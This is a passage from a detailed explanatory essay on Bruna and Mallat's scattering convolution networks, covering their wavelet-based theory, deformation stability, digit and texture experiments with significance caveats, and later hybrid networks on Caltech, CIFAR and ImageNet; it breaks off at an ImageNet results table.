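# Bruna and Mallat's "Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks" (2013)

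## The problem in 2012 and how the scattering network works

*Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* is a paper on image recognition by Joan Bruna, then a doctoral student at the École Polytechnique near Paris, and the mathematician Stéphane Mallat. It describes a convolutional network, the type of program that was then taking over computer vision. Bruna and Mallat calculated all the network's filters in advance from a formula, whereas other designers let training data determine them. They posted the preprint in March 2012. The journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in September 2012 and printed it in August 2013.

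A filter is a small pattern of numbers. To apply it, a program lays the pattern over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the number on top of it, and records the sum of the products. Then it slides the pattern along by a pixel and repeats this. The operation is called convolution, written x ⋆ ψ for an image x and a filter ψ. The result is a new image, with large values wherever the old one resembles the pattern. A convolutional network does this with many filters, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, usually pools neighbouring values into one, and repeats the procedure on the output.

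Engineers had long designed such filters by hand. The best-known result was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe described in 2004. SIFT measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, sorts these gradients into eight directions, and adds up their strengths over a small neighbourhood. A person chose its filters, and data does not change them. Yann LeCun's convolutional networks instead learn their filters through back-propagation, an algorithm that adjusts every number in every filter to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples.

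Learned filters worked very well, but Bruna and Mallat (2012) pointed out that nobody understood why a network should have several layers, how many it needed, or which filters to use and which nonlinearity to put between them. Practitioners settled these questions by experiment, which took a good deal of expertise. Bruna and Mallat proposed to write down what a useful description of an image has to do, and then derive a network from those requirements.

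Bruna and Mallat built on about two years of earlier work. Mallat had presented a first version at a signal-processing conference in August 2010 and posted the theory as a preprint, *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011), the following January. Bruna and Mallat (2011) then tried the method on digits and textures in *Classification with Scattering Operators*, and *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011) followed in December.

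### What a digit classifier should ignore

A handwritten 3 shifted two pixels to the left is still the same 3, so a classifier can safely ignore position. But a classifier that ignored every slant, stretch and bend could not tell a 1 from a 7, because a 1 bent far enough becomes a 7. Bruna and Mallat therefore wanted a description of the image that stays the same when the image shifts (translation invariance) and changes a little when the image is slightly warped, in proportion to the size of the warping (deformation stability).

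To make this exact, let τ(u) be the distance and direction by which the warping displaces the image at position u, so that the warped image is x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)). If τ is the same everywhere, the image has merely shifted. Real warping means that τ varies from place to place, and its gradient ∇τ measures how fast. Write Φ(x) for the list of numbers that describes x. The requirement is then

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ max|∇τ|

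where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length and C is a constant that works for all images and all small warpings. A pure shift has ∇τ = 0, which makes the right-hand side zero, so the one inequality covers translation invariance too. It also helps the classifier. A description that changes in proportion to small warpings changes almost linearly, and simple linear methods can then remove most of the variation between one person's 3 and another's.

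The Fourier modulus is translation invariant, but it is too sensitive to warping to serve as Φ. The Fourier transform splits a signal into pure waves, each with a size and a phase, and the modulus keeps only the sizes. Shifting the signal changes only the phases, so the modulus stays the same. Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, used an example from sound to explain why warping is different. Stretching a signal by a small fraction ε moves a component at frequency ω by about ε times ω. A 1% stretch thus moves a component at frequency 10 by only 0.1, but one at frequency 1,000 by 10. If the higher component is 4 units wide, it moves from 998–1,002 to roughly 988–992. The two ranges do not overlap, so the Fourier modulus changes as much as it would if the signal were replaced by an unrelated one. A smaller stretch causes the same problem at a higher frequency, so no constant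 C works.

Aligning the images on a landmark before comparing them does not help either. Bruna and Mallat showed that the distance between two aligned images is always at least a fixed multiple of the distance between their Fourier moduli, so alignment has the same instability. The Fourier modulus also discards too much information. For example, it is identical for a single bright point and a wave of steadily rising frequency.

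The remedy is to measure high frequencies more coarsely. Suppose a filter's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it responds to, is half its centre frequency. A 1% stretch moves a component at 1,000 by 10, which is a fiftieth of the filter's width of 500. At 10,000, the same stretch moves a component by 100, which is still a fiftieth of the width because the filter is now 5,000 wide. Wavelets have this property. They are short oscillations, all copies of one pattern at different sizes, and smaller copies have higher frequencies and proportionally wider bands. ENS's web page *Scattering for Image Recognition* illustrates the difference with a small patch of waves, slightly enlarged and rotated. Most of the patch's Fourier energy moves to other frequencies, while most of the energy in the scattering network's output stays where it was.

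Later mathematics suggests that Bruna and Mallat had little freedom in this choice. In *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering*, Getter and Trapasso (2026) studied filters whose bands are narrower, relative to their frequency, than those of wavelets. These include curvelets and shearlets, which mathematicians designed to resolve edges more finely. For these filters, they constructed arbitrarily small, smooth warpings that push energy from one band into the next and change the first layer's output by a fixed amount. The output is stable only if the images are smooth enough. Wavelets avoid this problem because their bands are so wide that only a large warping could move energy across them.

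### Building the network

Bruna and Mallat used the Morlet wavelet, a wave whose amplitude follows a bell-shaped curve. The filter is complex-valued, so in practice it consists of two real patterns a quarter of a cycle apart. They made copies of it at sizes that double each time and rotated each copy to six orientations. Convolving an image with each filter gives a stack of images, each showing where the original contains detail of one size and orientation.

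When the image shifts, the wavelet outputs shift with it, so they are not yet invariant. Averaging each output over all positions would make it invariant, but the result would be zero for every image because the values in a wavelet sum to zero. Any other linear, shift-invariant quantity computed from the outputs is also zero, so the network must apply a nonlinear operation between the filter and the average.

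In *Group Invariant Scattering* (2012), Mallat derived the nonlinearity from three conditions. Applying it before or after a warping should give the same result, so it must act on each position separately. It should never increase the difference between two signals, and it should preserve their energy (the sum of the squared values). The functions that meet these conditions keep the size of each complex number, and the smoothest of them is the modulus, which discards the phase. Mallat also considered an alternative that corrects the phase using a measurement of the whole signal, but it leads back to the Fourier modulus and its instability.

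Over a patch of stripes, the wavelet output swings between positive and negative, while its modulus stays positive and measures how strong the stripes are at that place. *A new approach to observational cosmology using the scattering transform* (2020) describes the two steps similarly, with the wavelet choosing a scale and the modulus turning fluctuations at that scale into a local strength. This strength varies more slowly than the stripes, so the modulus moves information from high frequencies to low ones, where an average can preserve some of it.

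Next comes the average, a convolution with a bell-shaped window φ about 2^J pixels wide. For a first wavelet ψ₁ the output is

|x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ

and shifts much smaller than 2^J pixels barely affect it. This is an order-1 coefficient. If ψ₁ is a simple edge detector, in eight orientations at the finest scale, the formula gives approximately the SIFT numbers, so up to this point the network is a hand-designed descriptor of 2004 with better wavelets.

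The departure from SIFT begins with what the average destroys. A wide window blurs away all the variation in |x ⋆ ψ₁|, and Bruna and Mallat exhibited two plainly different images with identical order-1 coefficients. But that lost variation is itself an image, and wavelets can measure it. The network therefore filters |x ⋆ ψ₁| with a second wavelet ψ₂, takes the modulus again, and averages again:

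||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

These order-2 coefficients distinguish the two images. Mallat illustrates the kind of information they hold with a signal made of two waves, say at frequencies 1,000 and 1,030, both inside the band of one wide wavelet. That wavelet cannot separate the waves, but their sum beats, so the modulus of the wavelet output rises and falls at the difference frequency, 30. A second wavelet with a frequency near 30 detects the beat. The network thus recovers much of the fine frequency detail it lost in exchange for stability. In images, as Bruna and Mallat noted in 2011, order-2 coefficients record which pairs of sizes and directions occur together, and this can distinguish a corner or a junction from a plain edge.

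The process can continue for a third round or more, and each round adds a layer to the convolutional network. The network is unusual in that its filters are fixed and it outputs averages at every layer. Most networks of the time produced output only at the last layer. The order-0 output is the blurred image x ⋆ φ.

### The deformation bound

The construction would be of limited interest if several layers of filtering and modulus undid the stability of a single wavelet. Mallat proved in *Group Invariant Scattering* that they do not. In the form that Bruna and Mallat printed, with Sx for the complete output of the network, the result is

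‖Sx_τ − Sx‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (2^(−J) max|τ| + max|∇τ|)

Here m is the highest order the network computes, C is a constant, and τ is the displacement as before. The term 2^(−J) max|τ| accounts for moving the image. A one-pixel shift under an 8-pixel window contributes 1/8, and doubling the window halves that contribution. The term max|∇τ| accounts for bending the image, and changing the window doesn't reduce it. Once the window is wide enough for the bending term to dominate, the inequality becomes the stability requirement from the start of the argument.

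The proof splits the change in the output into two parts. One comes from the final average, whose output changes slightly when its input shifts. The other is the difference between filtering a warped image and warping a filtered one. Bounding this difference is the hard step, and for it Mallat needed wavelets whose frequency bands widen at higher frequencies. The modulus adds no further change, because applying it before or after a warping gives the same result. The factor m appears because every layer repeats the same operation.

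The printed formula somewhat simplifies Mallat's theorem, which also contains a term for the curvature of the displacement and a logarithmic factor. The curvature term is negligible when the warping is smooth, and the logarithmic factor can be absorbed into the constant for images of limited extent. The theorem also assumes that |∇τ| is at most one half. It establishes only that some C exists, so it guarantees proportionality but does not give the size of the change for a given digit. Mallat also showed that enlarging or shrinking an image by a small fraction s changes the output by an amount of order s and no less, so the network does register warping, including the kind that gradually turns a 1 into a 7.

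### Why two orders are enough, and what they cost

Mallat also proved that, for suitable wavelets, the energies of all the orders add up to exactly the energy of the image. Morgenshtern (2019), in *Lecture 21*, noted that a linear transform could not both preserve energy and ignore shifts, because an image and its shifted copy differ, and the transform would have to preserve the energy of that difference. The scattering network can do both because the modulus makes it nonlinear, so its output for the difference of two images is not the difference of their outputs.

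The depth the network needs depends on how the energy is distributed among the orders. Bruna and Mallat measured this distribution on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, after setting each image's average brightness to zero. The table gives the percentage of energy in each order for three window sizes.

| Window | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
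| 8 pixels (J = 3) | 76.3 | 21.9 | 1.5 | 0.02 | – |
| 32 pixels (J = 5) | 44.6 | 45.3 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 128 pixels (J = 7) | 0 | 73.4 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 0.25 |

With the widest window, the blurred image holds none of the energy, orders 1 and 2 together hold about 95%, and higher orders hold little. This happens because the modulus moves energy to lower frequencies, which is also what makes it useful. At every layer, the average captures the energy that has already reached low frequencies, and only the rest passes to the next layer. Waldspurger (2016), in *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients*, made this precise for one-dimensional signals by proving that the n-th layer is almost insensitive to frequencies below a limit that grows exponentially with n. Deep layers therefore depend almost entirely on the signal's highest frequencies. Her proof covers Morlet wavelets, which Mallat's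 stricter conditions had excluded.

These results don't show that two orders are enough for every signal. Waldspurger's limit barely constrains signals with most of their energy at extremely high frequencies, and *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* (2024) showed that with wavelet filters, the energy left for deeper layers can shrink arbitrarily slowly. Measurements on natural images are what justify stopping at order 2. Energy is also only a rough guide to usefulness. With the 8-pixel window, order 2 holds only 1.5% of the energy in these photographs, but it clearly lowered the error rate on digits, while order 3 made almost no difference.

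The falling frequencies save computation as well. Since |x ⋆ ψ₁| varies more slowly than the detail ψ₁ responds to, a second wavelet of the same size or smaller finds next to nothing in it, and the program can skip all such pairs. For handwritten digits Bruna and Mallat used J = 3, a window of 8 pixels, which matches the largest displacements they saw between digits of one class. With three wavelet sizes and six orientations, the numbers at each position are these:

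- order 0: 1 local average;
- order 1: 3 sizes × 6 orientations = 18;
- order 2: 3 pairs of a smaller and a larger size × 6 × 6 orientations = 108.

That makes 127 numbers at each position. A third order would add another 216, from one increasing sequence of three sizes and 6 × 6 × 6 choices of orientation. Because the window blurs over 8 pixels, the program needs to record its output only every 8 pixels. This gives a 4 by 4 grid of positions, so a digit becomes 16 × 127 = 2,032 numbers.

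Many of these coefficients are nearly redundant because those at neighbouring sizes and orientations tend to rise and fall together. Bruna and Mallat therefore applied a cosine transform across sizes and orientations, which gathers the shared variation into a few numbers, and kept the lower-frequency half. On natural images, that half contains more than 99.5% of the energy. This leaves 1,016 numbers per digit, slightly fewer than the 1,024 pixels in the 32-by-32 frame that the grid covers. Only the classifier that receives these numbers is trained.

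## The experiments on digits and textures

Bruna and Mallat tried two methods for the classifier, the only part of the system that learns. One was rigid and the other flexible, and which did better depended mostly on the number of training images.

### Two classifiers on fixed features

The affine PCA classifier, which Bruna and Mallat had already used in 2011, builds a separate model of each class. For the digit 3, it averages the scattering coefficients of all the training 3s, then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the d directions in which real 3s differ most from that average. One direction might correspond to slanting the digit, another to widening its lower curve. The average and the d directions define a flat space of plausible 3s. To classify a new image, the classifier measures the distance from the image's coefficients to each class's space and picks the nearest class.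 This distance ignores any difference from the class average along the d directions.

This method depends on deformation stability, because if bending a handwritten 3 moved its coefficients along a sharply curved path, no flat space with few dimensions could approximate them well.

The second classifier is a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel. The kernel measures the similarity of two images by a bell-shaped function of the distance between their coefficients, which lets the SVM draw curved boundaries between classes. The SVM also trains on all classes together, so it can adapt its boundary to the region where 4s and 9s look alike, whereas the affine PCA classifier models each class separately, except when setting d.

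Bruna and Mallat used cross-validation to choose the width of the SVM's bell curve, the width of the network's averaging window, and d. This means they trained on some of the labelled images and counted errors on the rest. The labelled data therefore influenced one setting of the network, the window's width, but did not adjust the numbers in its filters.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Bruna and Mallat trained on subsets of different sizes, without adding distorted copies, and always tested on the full test set. The table gives the percentage of errors for scattering coefficients up to order 2 and for a learned convolutional network. The figures come from the preprint and also appear on ENS's project page.

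| Training digits | Scattering, affine PCA | Scattering, SVM | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 5,000 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With 300 training digits, there are only about thirty examples of each class, so any estimate of how a thousand coefficients vary together is very noisy. The affine PCA classifier reduces the effect of this noise by estimating only a few directions (cross-validation chose d = 5 at this size) and treating all the others alike. An SVM is more flexible, and with so little data it fits some chance patterns in the training set. PCA also did better than the SVM on raw pixels, with an error rate of 14.5% against 15.4% for 300 digits.

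More data allows a richer model of each class. With 40,000 training digits, the dimension d rose to 140, and the correct class's model missed only 2% of the coefficients' energy, down from 30%. But an affine space can model only so much of the variation in handwriting. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 digits, the affine PCA classifier's error fell from 0.88% to 0.7%, while the SVM's fell from 1.0% to 0.43%.

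With all 60,000 training digits, the SVM's error rate was 1.4% on raw pixels, 0.8% on the Fourier modulus computed in 8-pixel windows, 0.62% on order-1 scattering, and 0.43% when order 2 was added. Bruna and Mallat say order 2 reduces errors by about 30%. That is a rough average, since with affine PCA the reduction was 2% at 1,000 training digits and 48% at 60,000. Scattering's advantage over the Fourier modulus also grew with the training set. They explain that a classifier with more examples can use finer detail, where the Fourier modulus is unstable.

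Bruna and Mallat described the network in the "learned network" column as one that learns all its filters by back-propagation. However, its figures from 300 to 40,000 digits are identical to those that Ranzato, Huang and colleagues reported for a different procedure in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition* (2007). Their network first learned its filters from all 60,000 MNIST training images, without labels, by trying to reconstruct small patches of the images. Only the top two layers then learned from the labelled subset, which contained 300 digits for the network with 7.18% error. When Ranzato and colleagues trained every layer on the labelled subset alone, the error was 10.63% at 300 digits and 1.98% at 5,000. The scattering network's advantage on small training sets was therefore larger than it appears in the table.

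Ranzato and colleagues also ran a third version, with random filters in the lower layers that training never changed. With 300 labeled training digits, its error rate was 8.51%, lower than the fully trained network's. Fixing the filters, even at random values, helped with so few labels because the network had less to fit. Wavelets did much better (4.7%), though with a different classifier on top. According to Ranzato and colleagues, the best published result for 300 digits was already 3%, from a model by Amit and Trouvé that represents a digit as a patchwork of movable parts.

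### How large the digit margin is

The most quoted result is in the last row of the table, where the scattering network has an error rate of 0.43%, compared with 0.53% for a learned network that Jarrett and colleagues published in 2009. On 10,000 test digits, that is 43 errors compared with 53.

A difference of ten digits is about what chance would produce. If the two programs made their mistakes independently, the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of about √(43 + 53), or 9.8. Both programs read the same digits, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if most of the mistakes were on the same images. Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, counted differences of more than 0.1 percentage points on this test as significant, and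 this one is exactly 0.1. *PCANet* (2014), which introduced a network with very simple learned filters, listed 0.43% as the lowest rate without distorted copies but described the differences among the leading methods as "not so statistically meaningful". This is a general problem with MNIST because error rates are so low. *Cold Case* (2019), which re-examines 25 years of MNIST results, therefore starts with how to compute confidence intervals.

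Changing a learned network's random starting values can change its error rate by as much as the gap. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber trained five networks with the same architecture on the original digits from different random starts, and the networks' error rates ranged from 0.40% to 0.53%.

Those networks did train on distorted copies, which put learned filters well ahead. Before each pass through the data, Cireşan and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated, scaled and bent the training digits. By averaging the outputs of 35 networks, they reached an error rate of 0.23%, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. They also listed four earlier results between 0.27% and 0.40%, all below the scattering network's 0.43%. Their report came out in February 2012, a month before the scattering preprint. Bruna and Mallat claimed the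 best result only for training sets without added deformations.

Testing without distorted copies of the training images is a fair way to compare what each method extracts from the same 60,000 images. But it puts the learned network at a disadvantage. A learned network gets much of its tolerance to bending, such as recognizing a slightly bent 3 as a 3, from distorted copies, whereas the scattering network has that tolerance built into its formulas. The safest reading of the MNIST result is that fixed filters equalled learned ones on this task when neither had extra images, and even that was surprising in 2012.

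### Other digit tests

The US Postal Service collection (USPS) is smaller, with 7,291 training and 2,007 test images of 16 by 16 pixels. The scattering network had an error rate of 2.7% with the SVM, and 2.6% or 2.3% with affine PCA, depending on how Bruna and Mallat rescaled the coefficients. The best earlier method, at 2.4%, was an SVM with tangent distance kernels, which reduce the effect of small deformations when comparing two images. The 0.1-point difference between this method and the best scattering result is about two test images, and the choice of rescaling changed the error rate by 0.3 points.

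The difference was much clearer on rotated digits. The scattering network is not invariant to rotation, so the affine PCA classifier has to handle it by ignoring more directions, which also discards information that could separate the classes. On randomly rotated MNIST digits, with 12,000 for training and 50,000 for testing, the error rate was 8% with order 1 alone and 4.4% with order 2 added. Chance cannot explain such a gap on a test set this large. The preprint compares the result with 8.8% for a "convolutional" network, but that figure comes from Larochelle and colleagues, whose network was fully connected. It had no sliding filters, so its design did not account for the fact that a pattern can appear anywhere in the image. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether fixed or learned filters work better. *PCANet* lists a learned model named TIRBM at 4.2% on rotated digits,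 slightly better than scattering.

Bruna and Mallat also enlarged or shrank the digits by random factors of up to √2. For this test they removed the 9s, which look like 6s when rotated, and trained on 1,000 examples of each remaining digit. With order 2, scaling raised the error only from 0.8% to 1%, rotation raised it to 3.3%, and both together raised it to 5.5%. With order 1 alone, the error with both scaling and rotation was 12%.

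*PCANet* reports results for the same kind of scattering network with a linear SVM, which draws only flat boundaries, instead of the affine PCA classifier. Its error on rotated digits was 7.48%, compared with 4.4% with affine PCA and 8.47% for a two-layer network with random filters. On upright digits with 10,000 training images, scattering and random filters performed about equally, with errors of 1.27% and 1.25%. When the digits had patches of photographs as backgrounds, random filters had the lower error, 11.65% against 18.40%. Scattering had the lower error at telling tall rectangles from wide ones against a similar background, 8.02% against 17.00%. The random-filter network also processed its filter outputs differently, converting them to binary codes and counting them in blocks, but these tests still suggest that wavelets help most when the images vary by shifting and bending, and that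 the affine PCA classifier accounts for part of the success on digits.

### Why order 2 can separate textures

Two photographs of the same cloth can differ at every pixel, but the cloth is still easy to recognise because the photographs share the same statistics. Bruna and Mallat therefore modelled a texture as a stationary process, a random image whose statistics are the same at every position.

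The standard statistical description of a texture is its power spectrum, which gives the average energy at each frequency. It depends only on second-order moments, the averages of products of two pixel values a given distance apart. Very different textures can have the same second-order moments. To show this, Bruna and Mallat paired a photograph from the Brodatz collection of textures with Gaussian noise that looks nothing like it but has the same power spectrum.

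A scattering coefficient of order m depends on moments up to order 2^m. Roughly, this is because the squared size of a wavelet output is a sum of products of two pixel values, so order 1 involves pairs. Filtering the result and taking the modulus again combines these pairs into products of four. Order 2 thus contains information about fourth-order moments, which differ between the photograph and the noise.

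In a texture with sharp edges, a wavelet output is close to zero over most of the image and large at the edges. In Gaussian noise, it is spread much more evenly. The two outputs may have the same average strength, which is all that order 1 measures when the window is as wide as the image. But the strength varies far more from place to place in the texture with edges, and order 2 measures that variation.

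Bruna and Mallat measured the squared distance between the photograph's coefficients and the average coefficients of the noise, then divided it by the typical squared distance for samples of the noise. A ratio of 1 means that this measure doesn't distinguish the photograph from a sample of the noise. The ratio was 1 at the first order and 5 at the second.

A program could also compute fourth-order moments directly, but multiplying four pixel values together lets a few extreme pixels dominate the average, so an estimate from a single image is unreliable. Bruna and Mallat pointed out that scattering avoids this because neither the filters nor the modulus can increase the difference between two images. Scattering estimates also become steadier as the window widens. On the Brodatz textures, their random variation fell from 85% of the image's energy with a 2-pixel window to 2.5% with a 128-pixel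 one. Position carries no information in a texture, so there is no reason to avoid a very wide window, and cross-validation selected one as wide as the whole image.

### Photographs of materials

The CUReT collection contains photographs of 61 materials, taken from various angles and under various lights. The standard version has 92 images of each material, each 200 by 200 pixels. Bruna and Mallat evened out the brightness and contrast of every image, trained on 46 randomly chosen images per material, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten such splits. All the features in this table were given to the same affine PCA classifier.

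| Features | Errors (%) | Wrong images per split (of 2,806) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 17 | 477 |
| Fourier power spectrum | 1 | 28 |
| Scattering, order 1 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Scattering, order 2 | 0.2 | 6 |

In the preprint, Bruna and Mallat compared scattering's 0.2% error rate with two earlier results, 1.53% for an SVM on textons (a dictionary of typical small patches) and about 2.4% for a model of how neighbouring pixels depend on each other. They also stated that the plain Fourier spectrum, at 1%, had beaten all previous methods. In the published version they dropped that claim and added two earlier results they had missed, 1.4% for a method called basic image features and 1% for histograms of image variations. Scattering cut the best earlier error rate by a factor of five on this longer list, compared with almost eight on the preprint's list.

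The classifier still handled rotation crudely, mostly by averaging the coefficients over orientations. In 2012, Sifre and Mallat added a second set of fixed wavelets that run across the orientations, which supplied an invariance that the classifier had been approximating from data. ENS's page gives their results on Outex, a texture test in which all the training images have the same orientation and the test images do not. They classified 98.75% of images correctly, against 98.26% for the best rival. When the surfaces were also tilted, the figures were 93.07% and 78.02%.

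### How much of the texture result is due to the filters

Most of the improvement on CUReT came from replacing pixels with the Fourier spectrum, which involves no wavelets. This reduced the error rate from 17% to 1%. The spectrum and the affine PCA classifier were enough to equal the best published result. The full scattering network reduced the error rate further, to 0.2%.

Order 1 halved the error, which is odd because it depends on nearly the same statistics as the spectrum. In the preprint, Bruna and Mallat suggested that wavelet bands, which double in width from one to the next, probably suit natural textures better than the equal bands of a Fourier transform. In the published version, they gave another reason, which is that order 1 averages the sizes of the wavelet outputs, whereas the spectrum averages their squares, which fluctuate more. On either account, order 1 measures much the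 same thing as the spectrum but more reliably, and the new information about the texture comes from order 2.

*PCANet* provides a comparison with other filters, also with 46 training images per material and ten random splits. Its networks used random filters, filters learned by applying PCA to small patches of the training images, or filters learned using the class labels. The table gives the percentage of errors.

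| Filters | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Learned from patches | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Learned with class labels | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Wavelets (scattering) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With one layer, wavelets did no better than filters learned from patches, and even random filters came close. Wavelets did better only with a second layer, where the theory of fourth-order moments predicts a benefit. But the filters were not the only difference, since the scattering results use the affine PCA classifier, while the other networks fed histograms to a linear SVM. The difference between error rates of 0.39% and 0.20% is also only about five images per split, and the ten splits are not independent tests because they all draw on the same 5,612 photographs. By then CUReT was too easy to rank filters with much confidence, as a random two-layer network made less than half as many errors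 on it as the best method published before scattering.

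## From digits to photographs, 2013 to 2018

Handwritten digits and close-ups of cloth vary mostly in ways that Bruna and Mallat's formulas cover, such as shifts, small bends and the randomness of a texture. Photographs of objects are harder because two chairs can differ in style, colour and background, and nobody can write down in advance the transformations that turn one chair into another. Bruna and Mallat acknowledged this limit from the start, but described it differently in the preprint and the journal.

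### Two versions of the conclusion

In the preprint, Bruna and Mallat wrote that object photographs in collections such as Caltech-101 and Pascal vary in ways that shifts, rotations and similar transformations cannot describe, so a program has to adapt to this variation using training data. They added that networks with learned filters can do this, "but learning translation invariant filters is not necessary". They suggested using scattering for the first two layers and learning only the later ones.

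In the journal version, Bruna and Mallat removed the quoted words. They now called learning necessary for complex collections, and their example was the harder Caltech-256 instead of Caltech-101. They again proposed scattering for the first two layers, this time because removing the effects of shifts and rotations "can help in learning the next layers". The design was the same, but they now presented the fixed early layers as an aid to learning rather than a substitute for it. Bruna and Mallat had not tested object recognition, so both statements were conjectures. Both also referred to unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabeled images.

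Five researchers who worked on learned networks recommended the paper for acceptance: Samy Bengio, Li Deng, Hugo Larochelle, Honglak Lee and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. By the time it was printed, Bruna had moved to New York University, where LeCun taught, and he and LeCun wrote a paper with Arthur Szlam on networks that learn which transformations to ignore.

### Photographs of objects

In *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2014) tested a scattering network on the two Caltech image collections. Rotating an image moves its coefficients from one orientation to the next, so they added wavelets that run across the orientations, like those Sifre and Mallat had used on textures.

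They compared the result with a network that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A linear SVM classified the Caltech images from the output of one, two, three or all seven of that network's layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 30 training images per class on Caltech-101 and 60 on Caltech-256.

| Layers | Scattering, Caltech-101 | Learned, Caltech-101 | Scattering, Caltech-256 | Learned, Caltech-256 |
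|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| 3 | – | 72.3 | – | 46.0 |
| 7 | – | 85.5 | – | 72.6 |

With two layers each, scattering was slightly ahead of the learned network on Caltech-101 and 5 points behind on Caltech-256, where scattering used grey images. This comparison somewhat favors the fixed filters, because the learned network's early layers had been trained to feed five more layers, not a classifier. The learned network also kept improving with depth, while a third layer of wavelets did not reduce scattering's errors. Oyallon and colleagues concluded that the third and later layers seem to need learned filters. Learning could help even in the second layer. They cited a method that reached 73.4% on Caltech-101 and 47.7% on Caltech-256 by applying SIFT and then a dictionary of patterns learned without labels.

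Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, described the 2013 network as "not powerful enough to classify complex objects". They kept the filtering across angles that Sifre and Mallat had used for textures, but not the full invariance to rotation, because most objects have a usual way up and their orientation helps to identify them. The classifier could learn how much of the orientation to ignore. They also took the logarithm of each coefficient, so that a change in lighting adds to the coefficients instead of multiplying them and a linear step can remove it. They then used the labels to select the coefficients that best predicted each class, about one in thirty, and passed these to an SVM.

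Besides Caltech, they tested this system on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain colour photographs only 32 pixels wide, in 10 and 100 classes. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the best unsupervised method and the best supervised network they listed.

| Collection | Scattering | Unsupervised learning | Learning with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
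| Caltech-256 | 43.6 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 65.4 |

For Caltech, the networks in the last column were pretrained on ImageNet, so CIFAR gives the fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with labels made fewer than half as many errors as scattering.

Filtering across angles contributed little on CIFAR-10. Ordinary scattering up to order 2 reached 80.3% accuracy with the new classifier. Filtering across angles added 1.2 points, and selecting coefficients added another 0.8. On the larger Caltech-101 images, where a rotation moves details by more pixels, these steps added 4.5 and 5.4 points. Adding order 2 raised accuracy more than either step, from 72.6% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.8% to 70.0% on Caltech-101.

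Bruna and Mallat had expected unsupervised learning to handle the variation that wavelets miss, but it closed only a small part of the gap on CIFAR-10. Oyallon and Mallat inferred that unsupervised methods capture little geometry beyond rigid movements and small deformations, which scattering already covers. They noted that building wavelets for a given family of transformations is not difficult. Finding out which families matter is harder, but networks trained with labels seemed able to do it.

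In *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* (2017), Cotter and Kingsbury looked for the missing patterns directly. For each scattering output, they found the nine ImageNet photographs that produced the largest values, then ran the network backwards to see which part of each photograph was responsible. This required storing the phases that the modulus normally discards. Order-1 outputs responded to edges, much like the first layer of a learned network. Order-2 outputs responded to checkerboards and rippled edges, whereas the second layer of the learned network VGG also responded to corners, crosses and curves. Cotter and Kingsbury suggested that this might explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where they put scattering at 83% and learned networks at 93%. They also designed fixed filters that combine orientations to detect corners, but they did not test whether these improve classification, so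 their explanation remained a hypothesis.

### Fixed layers below learned ones

In both versions of their conclusion, Bruna and Mallat had proposed using scattering as the first layers of a learned network. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) tested this in *Scaling the Scattering Transform* on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, 50,000 test photographs and 1,000 classes. They trained the learned layers with labels, whereas Bruna and Mallat had unsupervised methods in mind.

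Speed had been an obstacle because older software computed one whole layer of the scattering network before starting the next, and the intermediate images took up too much memory for a graphics processor. Oyallon's group finished each branch of the computation before starting another, so the program could reuse the same memory. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues reported in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), an extended version of the work, that the time to process a batch of 128 colour images, each 256 pixels wide, fell from 160 seconds to 0.71.

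Their first hybrid network used a 16-pixel averaging window, which turned each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid with 1,251 scattering coefficients at each position. Three learned layers of 1×1 convolutions followed. A 1×1 convolution mixes the numbers at one position without using those at neighbouring positions, so each output of these layers depended only on a patch about 16 pixels wide. Fully connected layers then combined all the positions. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the network ranked the correct class first (top-1) or among the first five (top-5).

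| Method | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT, unsupervised encoding, SVM | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| SIFT, unsupervised encoding, learned layers | 55.6 | 78.4 |
| AlexNet | 56.9 | 80.1 |
| Scattering, 1×1 convolutions, learned layers | 57.0 | 79.6 |

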